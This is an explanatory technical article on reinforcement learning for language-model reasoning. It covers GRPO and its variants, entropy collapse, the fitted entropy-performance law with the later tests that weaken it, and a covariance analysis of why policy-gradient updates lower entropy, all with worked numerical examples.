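# Entropy collapse and training instability in reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, and evolutionary search as an alternative

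## How reinforcement learning trains a language model to reason

Reinforcement learning is the main way AI developers teach language models to reason through problems in mathematics, programming and science. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. This training tends to make a model's answers more and more alike, which researchers call entropy collapse. In some runs, accuracy also falls and doesn't recover. These failures are one reason for the interest in evolutionary search, an older family of methods that vary a set of candidates, score them and build on the ones that did well.

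### Policy, reward and gradient

A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Sampling software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response is complete. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. A complete response sampled during training is called a rollout, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Because each draw is random, one prompt yields many different rollouts, some right and some wrong. Training depends on this variation, which researchers track using policy entropy, the average uncertainty of the next-token distribution.

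The reward comes from a verifier, a program or model that scores the finished answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. In mathematics, it can compare the final answer with a known one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 12-billion-parameter coding model from the software company JetBrains, lists other kinds of reward. For some programming tasks, the reward is the fraction of tests that the code passes. For office tasks such as calendar and email work, the verifier replays the model's actions and compares the outcome with the correct end state. These checks score only the result, so a correct number reached by bad reasoning still earns a 1.

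Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ over all prompts and rollouts. The policy gradient is the direction in which to move the weights to do that. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, write it in the standard form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

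Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to change the weights to make that token more likely at that point. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards through the network to find each weight's effect on the output. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage $A_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. The reward enters only as a number, so the verifier doesn't have to be differentiable and can be a test suite instead of a formula.

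The simplest choice, an algorithm called REINFORCE, uses the raw reward as the advantage. With rewards of 0 and 1, wrong answers then contribute nothing and the gradient estimate is very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward on that prompt, addresses both problems. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) presents the proof that this leaves the average gradient unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on which token came up. The proof relies on the fact that the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to 1, so they can't all rise together.

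### One GRPO step

GRPO differs from its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in how it computes the baseline. PPO trains a second network, the value model or critic, to predict the reward from any point in a response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two objections to this approach for language models. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it requires substantial memory and computation. It is also hard to train because it must be accurate at every token, while usually only the last token receives a score. GRPO drops the value model, samples several responses to the same prompt, and uses their average reward as the baseline.

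Suppose the group size $G$ is 8 and two of the eight responses are correct. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which comes to (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 for each correct response and (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58 for each wrong one. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones cancel exactly. (The figures use the population standard deviation, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, define it. Code that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

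A correct response gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. If only one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and each wrong response gets −0.38. If seven are correct, the one wrong response gets −2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no gradient. Mishra and colleagues call this a natural curriculum, because the gradient comes only from problems that the model sometimes solves. For the same reason, the training signal from a problem disappears as the model comes to always pass or always fail it.

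Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. In a correct solution 2,000 tokens long, all 2,000 get +1.73, including a false start on the first line and any filler. Mishra and colleagues derive this from the reward arriving only at the end. They regard it as GRPO's main weakness for multi-step reasoning, because the method can separate good responses from bad ones but can't separate good steps from bad steps within a response. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with groups of two, four and eight responses. In all three cases the gradient was concentrated in about two directions in weight space. This result is most informative for groups of eight, since two responses could never have given more than two directions. The model still learned faster with larger groups, presumably because they estimate those directions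 better.

With the advantages in hand, the training software maximises the GRPO objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{avg}_i\;\mathrm{avg}_t\;\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\Big)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The software averages first over the tokens $t$ of each response and then over the $G$ responses in the group. The importance ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1 and moves away from that value as the weights change.

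Clipping limits how much the objective can reward that drift on one batch of rollouts. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 at sampling and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2. The objective rewards raising that probability only up to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, and lowering it only down to 0.08 if the advantage is negative. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced this method, explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval. Updates driven by other tokens can still carry the probability past the limit. If a token with positive advantage has become less likely, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so the full gradient remains to raise the token's probability again.

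The last term is optional. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence token by token as $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. Halving a token's probability relative to the reference model gives a penalty of $0.31\beta$, and doubling it gives $0.19\beta$, where $\beta$ is the term's coefficient.

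GRPO, which drops the value model, scored about as well as PPO in one small comparison. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) compares the two algorithms on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After 250 steps with a 3-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 0.5665 and GRPO 0.5747 on a reward made up mostly of accuracy. The result covers only one small model and one puzzle, but it fits the view that GRPO's appeal is mostly that it uses fewer computing resources.

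### On-policy and off-policy updates

An update is on-policy when its rollouts came from the model being updated, and off-policy when they came from an older copy or another model. Strictly on-policy training is slow because every change to the weights makes the stored rollouts stale, so new ones must be generated. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the common compromise of generating one large batch, splitting it into mini-batches and making an update on each. Only the first of those updates is on-policy. Asynchronous systems run generation and training at the same time on separate chips; the recipe in *Mellum2 Technical Report* allows rollouts up to two training steps old. Even with identical weights, the sampling and training software can compute slightly different probabilities, so nominally on-policy training may be slightly off-policy.

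The importance ratio corrects for this. A token that the current model would produce 10% more often than the old one counts 10% more. In the original GRPO experiment, DeepSeek made only one update per batch, so the ratio stayed at 1 and the clip had no effect.

### From the 2024 paper to current recipes

*DeepSeekMath* also differed from current practice in using a learned reward model to score responses. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, with 64 responses to each. The trained model reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In January 2025, DeepSeek replaced the learned reward model with simple rules for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained this model by applying GRPO to a base model without any supervised examples, rewarding only accuracy and correct format.

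Several variants followed, each fixing part of the formula. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, groups the best known by the problem they address. Dr. GRPO removes a bias towards long answers. The original objective averages over each response's own length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer receives a tenth of the penalty it would in a 100-token one. GSPO computes one importance ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. It is meant mainly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network and can collapse under token-level ratios.

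DAPO makes several changes to the training objective. In the version given in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which uses DAPO for mathematics, every token in the group has equal weight, the clip has separate lower and upper bounds, groups whose results are all the same are excluded, and there is no KL penalty. Raising the upper bound, known as clip-higher, lets the probabilities of tokens with positive advantage increase further.

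Developers of large models combine these parts in different ways. *GLM-5* (2026), which reports on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the Mellum report both use clip-higher from DAPO, but they treat the standard deviation differently.

| Report | Advantage | Clip bounds | KL penalty | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | symmetric | coefficient 0.04 | one update per batch |
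| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | reward minus group mean | symmetric | weak or absent for mathematics | several updates per batch |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | reward minus group mean, divided by standard deviation | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | none | on-policy |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | reward minus mean of the other responses | 0.2 below, 0.28 above | none | up to two steps old |

In the example with two correct answers out of eight, DeepSeek-V3.2's version gives correct answers an advantage of +0.75 and incorrect ones −0.25, while Mellum's gives +0.86 and −0.29. The Mellum report describes its changes as standard across recent open systems, which seems too strong given how much the other two differ from it. All three have, however, weakened or dropped the KL penalty.

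Such training can raise scores quickly. In 100 training steps, Mellum's reasoning variant rose from 20.0% to 58.4% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but fell from 75.1% to 69.9% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. GRPO also remains in use in some of the largest systems. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek still uses it to train a specialist model for each domain, but has replaced the later stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. In that stage's place, a single student model generates its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them.

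### Measuring what a model can solve

Those percentages measure how often one answer is right. A different measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each sample succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that the model solves a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 0.25 and a pass@8 of 0.90. A benchmark score averages pass@$k$ over problems, and the ranking of two models on that average can flip as $k$ grows. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.50 at every $k$. Another model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores only 0.30 at $k$ = 1 but 0.94 at $k$ = 8. The first model is better when each problem gets one attempt, but the second has wider coverage, which is the share of problems a model can solve given many samples.

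### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search can use the same verifier without the policy gradient. It keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly makes new ones by random change or by combining old ones (variation), runs the verifier on each (scoring), and gives the better ones more influence on the next round (selection). The candidates can be copies of the model. Evolution strategies make many copies with random noise added to the weights, score each copy, and move the original weights towards the noise that scored well. Ba and colleagues note that this takes only forward passes through the network and no backpropagation. The candidates can also be pieces of reasoning text, which the model writes, merges and revises while its weights stay fixed. GRPO's group of eight responses is a little like a population, since GRPO makes the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely,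 but it needs a gradient through the network to turn their scores into new weights.

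## What policy entropy is, and the evidence that it collapses

Policy entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At position $t$ in a response, it is

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. If one token has all the probability, the entropy is zero. The natural logarithm gives the result in nats. Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is then 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80 nats. With probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 it is 0.020 + 0.046 + 0.046 = 0.11 nats. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a more intuitive number: the first distribution is as uncertain as a choice between 2.2 equally likely tokens, and the second as a choice between 1.1.

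The figure that researchers plot during training is an average of these values. Cui and colleagues take a batch $\mathcal D$ of training prompts, sample a response $y$ of length $|y|$ to each, and average over positions and then over prompts:

$$\mathcal H=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H_t$$

Some papers define entropy over whole responses, which amounts to adding up the token entropies without dividing by length. This total and the per-token average can move in opposite directions in the same run. If the average halves while responses become three times as long, the total rises by half.

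Measured entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the software draws a token. At temperature 2, the probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and the entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.57 nats with no change to the weights. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) adjusts the temperature to compare models at the same entropy. On problems from AMC, an American mathematics competition, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B trained with reinforcement learning had an entropy of 0.22 at temperature 0.6. Its temperature had to be raised to 0.9 to match the original model's entropy of about 0.47.

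Entropy is also very unevenly distributed across tokens, which the average does not show. Most tokens in a solution are nearly certain given the preceding text, while a few have several plausible alternatives. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds that words which begin or connect steps, such as "first", "because" and "however", consistently have higher entropy. Training mostly changes entropy at these uncertain positions. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), which trained the base model Qwen3-14B with DAPO, the tokens with the highest initial entropy tended to gain the most, and the entropy of low-entropy tokens barely changed. Mean entropy can even fall while extreme uncertainty becomes more common. In the image-reasoning model described in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), mean entropy declined between training steps 140 and 220, but tokens with an entropy above 6.8 nats, equivalent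 to a choice among some 900 equally likely tokens, became more frequent.

### Entropy and other kinds of variety

Entropy does not measure how many ways a model can solve a problem. Suppose two models solve quadratic equations in 100-token responses, and each makes one fifty-fifty choice and is certain of every other token. The first model chooses between factoring and the quadratic formula. The second always factors, and chooses between starting with "So" and starting with "Thus". Both have an entropy of 0.69 nats at one position and zero elsewhere, for an average of 0.0069 nats per token.

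Both models always find the roots of $x^2-5x+6=0$, 2 and 3, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them either. The equation $x^2-5x+5=0$ has no whole-number factors. On this equation the models' entropies are still identical, but the first model succeeds half the time and has a pass@8 of 0.996, while the second fails however many samples it gets.

High entropy can also mean that a model makes many different mistakes. Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Diversity* that wrong lines of reasoning far outnumber right ones, so extra randomness tends to produce errors. They propose "effective entropy", which computes the entropy sum over whole responses but counts only the correct ones. However, effective entropy also rises when a model gets more answers right by the same method. They acknowledge this and measure the variety of methods separately.

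To count solution methods, one must decide when two solutions use different ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call two correct solutions different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take different viewpoints, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. Human annotators applying this definition to 80 pairs of solutions agreed on 80% of them, and a language-model judge matched the final human labels on 85%. The usual automatic measures did badly, rating lightly reworded solutions that shared a method as further apart than solutions with different methods.

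Lee and colleagues then used the judge to count how many distinct methods appear, on average, among 16 correct solutions to a problem.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Distinct methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 15.2% | 60.3% | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after GRPO | 27.8% | 64.4% | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 19.1% | 66.5% | 1.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO | 37.1% | 71.7% | 1.76 |

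Both models ended up using fewer methods per problem but were more likely to solve it within 32 attempts. So coverage can rise while the variety of methods falls, at least at this number of samples. A 7-billion-parameter model rewarded for varied text during training used only 1.52 methods per problem, fewer than with plain GRPO.

Token entropy can rise during training even as the model gives the same final answer more often. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, sampled 32 responses per question and computed the entropy of the answers, ignoring the reasoning. In ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from a long reinforcement-learning run, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 compared with its starting model, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 and answer entropy fell from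 1.61 to 0.61. Both models also became more accurate, and on a problem with one correct answer, more consistent answers are mostly what a user would want.

### The survey of eleven models

The main evidence for entropy collapse is a survey that Cui and colleagues published in May 2025. They trained 11 base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained further to follow instructions or reason. The models had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and came from four families: five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, three models from the French company Mistral, two Llama models from Meta and one DeepSeek mathematics model. They were trained on mathematics and programming tasks, with a verifier for each.

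Each training round sampled eight responses to each of 512 prompts and discarded prompts on which all eight succeeded or all eight failed. The clip range was the usual 0.2 on both sides. The objective had no KL penalty and no entropy bonus (a term that rewards the model for staying uncertain), so nothing in it kept entropy from falling. The weaker models trained on the easier GSM8K problems, so differences in results between model families are partly due to the training data.

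In every run, entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy on held-out problems rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps each, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two-thirds of training produced about 7% of the accuracy gain.

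These percentages are shares of each run's own total change, so they show when entropy fell but not how low it went, and "collapse" has no agreed numerical threshold. They also can't establish that one change caused the other. Many quantities in machine learning change quickly early in training and then flatten out, and any two that do will line up like this. Cui and colleagues propose that entropy falls because updates mostly reinforce tokens the model already favours, but that doesn't by itself explain why accuracy should stop rising.

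### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues went further and fitted a formula to the relationship. If $R$ is accuracy on the validation problems and $\mathcal H$ is policy entropy, then

$$R=-a\,e^{\mathcal H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 measurements, and the same form fitted every model and both kinds of task. It also fitted Qwen2.5 models that had already had instruction training.

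With made-up constants $a$ = 0.2 and $b$ = 0.7, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.7 − 0.2 × 2.23 = 25% at an entropy of 0.80 nats and 48% at 0.11 nats. Entropy can't go below zero, where $e^{\mathcal H}$ = 1, so accuracy can't exceed $b-a$, or 50%. A model at 0.11 nats can gain only about two more percentage points, however long it trains. The slope of the curve is $-a\,e^{\mathcal H}$, so the same drop in entropy also adds less accuracy when entropy is already low. This is why Cui and colleagues describe training as trading entropy for reward. They attribute the ceiling to the way entropy behaves in language models, whose output distributions are already narrow after pretraining, rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

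A formula with a ceiling could be used to forecast a run. For the Qwen2.5 family, they fitted $a$ and $b$ to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. At the final step, the error was 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the 36 steps were 15% of the run, and in the survey as a whole about three-quarters of the improvement came in the first 8%. If a model gains 20 points in total, fewer than five are left to predict by then, so an error of one or two points is a large share of the remaining gain. The formula also has no time variable, so it predicts the accuracy at a given entropy but not the step at which a run will reach it. It could still be useful for deciding early whether to stop a run.

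The constants $a$ and $b$ were the same whether Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO, RLOO (which uses the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline) or PRIME (which adds a learned reward for intermediate steps). Changing the training data did change the curve, and Cui and colleagues infer that the constants reflect the model and its data. Within the Qwen2.5 family, both constants also varied smoothly with the logarithm of model size, so in principle researchers could use small models to predict a large model's ceiling before training it. The evidence on algorithms is narrower than the evidence for the formula, since it comes from one model and three closely related policy-gradient methods.

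Cui and colleagues limit the law to runs without any intervention on entropy. They also say it may not be universal, because other groups who used different starting models or off-policy data had seen different entropy patterns. When Cui and colleagues intervened on entropy, they found no relationship between entropy and performance. One of their methods kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO's plateau and still scored better than plain GRPO, which puts it well off the law's curve.

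### Later tests

Other groups have reproduced the collapse itself. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), every model's entropy gradually collapsed under plain GRPO. The starting entropy and the speed of decline depended on the model's size and pretraining, and the entropy curve differed across three mathematics datasets. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) also describes collapse as common in GRPO training.

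Entropy collapse also occurs in the newer Qwen3 family and outside mathematics. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the model completes everyday tasks in simulated apps. With Qwen3, GRPO and a similar method called LOOP lost entropy early and did worse than the other algorithms tested. LOOP had done well with the older Qwen2.5-32B, so results from one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

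The two models whose token entropy rose in Wu and colleagues' measurements are not really counterexamples, because DAPO's clip-higher tends to raise entropy and ProRL's recipe included several measures against collapse. The survey describes the default behaviour of these algorithms, which a developer can change.

The law has held up less well, although the later evidence is indirect because it compares entropy with accuracy instead of refitting the formula. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy dipped, recovered and then stayed near that level. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems kept rising and overtook that of the run without the bonus, which had risen quickly and then stalled. This result doesn't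 contradict the formula, which excludes such interventions, but it undercuts the idea that models trade entropy for accuracy, since this model improved without a lasting loss of entropy.

Jin and colleagues also computed rank correlations between entropy and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. If accuracy always rose as entropy fell, as the formula implies within a run, the correlation would be −1. On the five mathematics benchmarks it ranged from −0.15 to +0.42. Only LiveCodeBench came close to −1, at −0.89, which is odd because the model was trained only on mathematics. Noise may partly explain the weak correlations, since most of a run takes place on the plateau, and a rank correlation gives small fluctuations there as much weight as the steep early rise. Even so, entropy was a poor guide to accuracy on the mathematics tasks the model was trained for.

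Changing the reward can also change entropy without much effect on accuracy. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained models to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. Rewarding only the answer made entropy drop sharply, and adding a reward for correct format kept it higher throughout, but accuracy ended up similar. The law might still hold with new constants for each reward, but it predicts much less if its constants change with the model, the data and the reward.

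The finding that the constants are independent of the algorithm doesn't extend to methods that alter entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several of these methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of them, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training but scored 61.0% with the smaller model and 71.0% with the larger one on MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. DAPO had the best score for the larger model, 77.2%. The methods' final rankings didn't follow the order of their entropies, and changed with model size and benchmark.

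In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a coin flip as the reward, so the reward contained no information about whether an answer was right. With clipping, entropy still fell steadily, and accuracy on MATH500 sometimes declined. Without clipping, entropy rose and accuracy often improved. When they switched to harder training problems, accuracy fluctuated with little improvement. This is the most artificial of these tests but perhaps the most telling, because it shows that entropy can fall for reasons unrelated to learning, and without accuracy improving.

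Rising entropy can also be a bad sign. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose in runs whose reward collapsed, across several models and datasets. The direction matches the formula, in which higher entropy goes with lower accuracy. But this is training collapse, in which the model loses abilities it had, whereas in the runs Cui and colleagues surveyed, entropy fell and accuracy stopped improving.

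## Why policy-gradient updates lower entropy

An update lowers entropy when it mostly raises the probability of tokens that are already likely, and raises entropy when it mostly raises the probability of rare ones. In reasoning training, likely tokens tend to lead to correct answers, so entropy usually falls. Cui and colleagues expressed this as a formula, building on a derivation by Jiacai Liu. A later analysis of single tokens leads to the same formula, but some experimental results don't fit it. Researchers also disagree about why a model stops using some correct ways of solving a problem.

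### The covariance formula

At each position in a response, the network computes a score called a logit, $z_a$, for every token $a$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_a=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing, so only relative changes matter. If an update changes the logits by $\Delta z_a$, then $\ln p_a$ changes by roughly $\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z}$, where the average weights each token by its probability. Putting this into the definition of entropy and ignoring terms that are negligible for small changes gives

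$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a p_a\,(\Delta z_a-\overline{\Delta z})\ln p_a=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \Delta z)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages together. Entropy therefore falls if the update mainly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

The next step is to find the logit change under policy gradient. Suppose the software samples token $a$, which has advantage $A_a$, and the learning rate is $\eta$. The gradient raises that token's logit by $\eta(1-p_a)A_a$ and lowers the logit of every other token $v$ by $\eta p_v A_a$. (A negative advantage reverses both.) Since advantages average to zero, most of these terms cancel when averaged over the tokens that could have come up, leaving $\Delta z_a=\eta\,p_aA_a$. Substituting this gives the theorem:

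$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$$

Cui and colleagues also give a version for natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how much the output distribution changes. In this version, the logit change is $\eta A_a$, without the factor $p_a$, and the covariance is between $\ln p$ and $A$.

### A worked example

Take again the three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whose entropy is 0.80 nats. Suppose the verifier gives a reward of 1 for the most common token and 0 for the others. The average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are 0.3, −0.7 and −0.7, and multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. The three log-probabilities differ from their average by +0.445, −0.808 and −1.501. The covariance is

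$$0.7(0.445)(0.21)+0.2(-0.808)(-0.14)+0.1(-1.501)(-0.07)\approx0.10$$

so entropy falls. With a learning rate of 0.1, the formula predicts a drop of 0.0099 nats, and recalculating the probabilities exactly gives the same figure.

If the verifier rewards only the rarest token, the advantages are −0.1, −0.1 and 0.9. The covariance is about −0.03, so entropy rises. But this holds only for the next small step. If the verifier keeps rewarding that token, it eventually becomes the most likely one, and each update from then on lowers entropy. A position with only one right token therefore ends up with almost no entropy, whatever its starting probabilities.

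The formula also helps explain why entropy falls quickly at first and then flattens. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, rewarding the common token gives a covariance of only 0.0026, about one thirty-seventh of the earlier figure. Rewarding one of the rare tokens gives −0.0013, so a distribution this narrow is also slow to widen.

### The assumptions and the check on Qwen2.5-7B

The theorem assumes that each token in each context has its own logit, which an update can change without affecting any other. It also assumes small steps. In the example, a learning rate of 10 would give a predicted entropy drop of 0.99 nats, which is impossible because the policy starts with only 0.80 nats.

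The first assumption fails for a real model because all contexts share the same weights. An update that makes "however" more likely at one point in a proof may also make it more likely in many other places. The derivation also ignores that changing the policy changes the text it generates, and therefore the contexts that follow. It also assumes plain gradient ascent with a correct advantage for each token. GRPO assigns the same advantage to every token in a response, and developers typically use the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each weight's update according to the sizes of recent gradients.

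Cui and colleagues tested the theorem on Qwen2.5-7B, using on-policy GRPO without clipping. They treated the whole response as a single action and divided its log-probability by its length, then computed the covariance within each prompt's group of responses. The curve of this covariance over training closely resembled the curve of entropy lost per step. Both were large early on and then settled at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which the theorem requires for entropy to fall steadily.

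Covariance was highest on easy prompts, where the model's most likely responses are usually right, so high probability and high advantage go together. On hard prompts, the most likely response is often wrong, and the covariance is smaller. A model that is well calibrated, meaning confident when it is right, therefore loses entropy faster.

This check is weaker than it looks, because any two curves that start high and then decline will resemble each other. Jin and colleagues ran a stricter test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In five training settings, they recorded both versions of the covariance, using single tokens, and found generally weak rank correlations with the measured change in entropy. They suggest AdamW as the reason, since the theorem assumes a simpler optimiser. Stale rollouts can't be the whole explanation, because one setting made only one update per batch. The formula seems to predict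 the direction of entropy over a run well, but the change at any particular step poorly.

### Three influences on the speed of collapse

Jin and colleagues also identified three settings that change how fast entropy falls: the clipping thresholds, the number of updates per batch, and the diversity of the training data. All their main runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 16 responses per problem, and the model's entropy before training was 0.366.

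| Training | Final entropy | Average accuracy, five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Two updates | 0.023 | 44.8% |
| Four updates | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Four updates, no negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Four updates, no positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Going from one update per batch to two cut the final entropy by about four-fifths. Jin and colleagues attribute this to off-policy updates, but two updates per batch also means more weight updates for the same number of rollouts, so the drop could come from either or both. Entropy rose with a higher upper clipping bound, and extra updates made it rise faster. More updates therefore seem to amplify the rise or fall in entropy that the other settings produce.

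The evidence on data diversity is less clear. The number of training problems mattered more than how similar they were. Training on the full set of about 17,000 problems left an entropy of 0.118, while 616 closely related problems left 0.024 and 616 random ones left almost as little, 0.029. With 5,031 problems, the random set left slightly less entropy than the related one. One possible reason is that a model that repeatedly sees the same few hundred problems finds them easy, and easy problems have the highest covariance.

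In the last two rows of the table, one run trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages and the other only on tokens with non-positive ones. Entropy collapsed in the first run and more than doubled in the second, yet their accuracies were almost the same. Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of collapse. They argue that the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, so a positive advantage makes these tokens even likelier and takes probability from the rest, while a negative advantage does the reverse.

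The covariance formula can't explain this gap, because to first order it implies that both runs should have lost entropy. Rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones differ only by a constant from rewards of 0 and −1, and subtracting a constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient. So for a single prompt with fresh rollouts, the average gradient from correct responses alone points in the same direction as the average gradient from wrong responses alone.

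The difference must come from something the formula leaves out. Clipping is one candidate, since it was active in both runs. It also determined whether entropy fell or rose in the coin-flip experiment by Chen and colleagues, where the covariance was zero on average. Shared weights are another candidate. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only on non-positive advantages, which should lower the probability of sampled responses, but after training the model gave higher average probabilities to both its correct and its incorrect responses.

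### Common tokens and rare tokens

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, worked out the effect of each sampled token separately. If the software samples a token with probability $p_a$ in a response with advantage $\hat A$, then

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\hat A\,\Phi(p_a),\qquad \Phi(p_a)=p_a(\ln p_a+H)-S$$

where $S$ is the average of $p(\ln p+H)$ over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. $\Phi$ is positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Making a common token more likely therefore lowers entropy, and making a rare one more likely raises it. A negative advantage reverses both effects.

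In the three-token example, $\Phi$ changes sign at a probability of about 0.60. The table gives each token's effect per unit of learning rate when its advantage is +1.

| Probability of the sampled token | Change in entropy | Probability × change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.141 | −0.0986 |
| 0.2 | +0.332 | +0.0665 |
| 0.1 | +0.321 | +0.0321 |

The last column sums to zero. Luo and colleagues prove that this holds for every distribution and call it the entropy neutrality identity. If a response's advantage is independent of which token was sampled at a given position, the expected effect on entropy there is zero. The effects cancel because common tokens are sampled more often, but rare ones have a larger effect each time.

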